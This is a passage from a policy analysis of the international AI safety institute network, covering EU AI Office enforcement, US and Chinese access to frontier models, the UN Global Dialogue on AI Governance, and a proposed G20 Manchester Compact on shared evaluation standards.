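Evaluators in different countries face several obstacles to acting together. The AI Office has had little part in designing the tests it might enforce. Adan and colleagues record that it ran models in the third exercise, but found no case of it designing a task or measure. Its confidential findings would also be hard to share. The Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable agreement, but the UK AISI and most other members are not regulators.

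The AI Office's legal power could also make developers more cautious with the rest of the network. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 analysis by the European think tank CFG, warned that the AI Office might find it hard to win companies' trust while enforcing the law against them. A developer that now shows the UK AISI an early model might hesitate if it thought the AI Office would see the results. The members could reduce this risk by sharing test methods with the AI Office but not results on named models.

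Like a British regulator, the AI Office could do little about a model that the developer kept off the EU market. An order to withdraw an American model might also start a trade dispute, as the European ban on hormone-treated beef did.

### Washington and Beijing

Most of the companies whose models the network would like to test answer to the US government. Apart from the United States, only Britain is known to test leading models before release, and it can lose that access if the US government objects. The other eight members probably get access to the models only when customers do.

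The unpublished American testing framework could make this worse. If it stops developers from sharing unreleased models with other governments, the network could study models only after their release. The reports on the joint exercises describe no test of an unreleased model, so the network would not lose any work it is known to do, but it could not take the most useful next step, which is testing models before release.

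China is not a member of the network, although its companies make the best downloadable models. Members can test those models without China's permission, as the American center did with DeepSeek's. But tests of a model that anyone can already download come too late to delay its release, and Chinese developers have little reason to change their products because of findings by a group in which their government has no say.

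Some Chinese researchers want closer cooperation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) calls for countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the evidence is "comparable, interpretable and reviewable". Zeng Yi leads work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is at the University of Cambridge. Contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and the British Standards Institution. The report assesses 24 countries and finds most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions. It says it does not represent any country's position, so it is not an offer from the Chinese government. But its first proposal is close to what the network already does, and a joint exercise on a downloadable model would let Chinese and Western testers compare methods without either side revealing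 secrets.

Belfield suggested in 2024 that the network could grow in stages into an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would check that countries regulated frontier AI properly, and would eventually inspect data centres. The network has completed the early stages of shared testing, but the later ones would need legal powers that no government has offered.

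### The UN dialogue and the Manchester Compact

Two wider forums include China. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, and a scientific panel of 40 experts to report to the Dialogue each year. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can bind governments or companies, and neither covers military AI. The panel is meant to summarise research and has no laboratory of its own. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list of experts by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

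Kenya's vote in the UN General Assembly is equal to America's, but the Assembly cannot test a model. The network can run tests, but a few rich members control most of the work and many countries do not belong to it. The UN's panel could use the network's results without either body changing its rules.

The other forum is the G20, where Britain wants the leaders to agree on the Manchester Compact at their summit in November 2027. According to Downing Street, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. All of the network's ten members except Kenya and Singapore have a seat in the G20. But the G20 normally works by consensus, so the United States or China could weaken the text or block it. Britain and the United States both refused to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

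G20 declarations are not legally binding either, but they can matter when regulators are ready to act on them, as bank supervisors were with Basel III. Britain and most other countries have no regulator that could do the same with a promise of independent checks on AI.

The standards that the UK AISI is writing for the G20 would add most if they covered agents and attacks on safeguards, which the network's first guide left out. Britain has also offered to help other countries with evaluation, but how much that helps them will depend on the terms. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants in joint tests get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the work and have clear rights to publish. On those terms, a country could repeat a British test and dispute the result.

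The Compact could also ask governments to say when they will accept another country's test in place of their own. They would probably need to agree on how hard evaluators should try to get the best performance from a model, since that choice alone changed the reading scores by more than nine points. They would also need some way to check each other's laboratories, as the Basel Committee's members check each other's rules. Each government could still set its own limit on risk.
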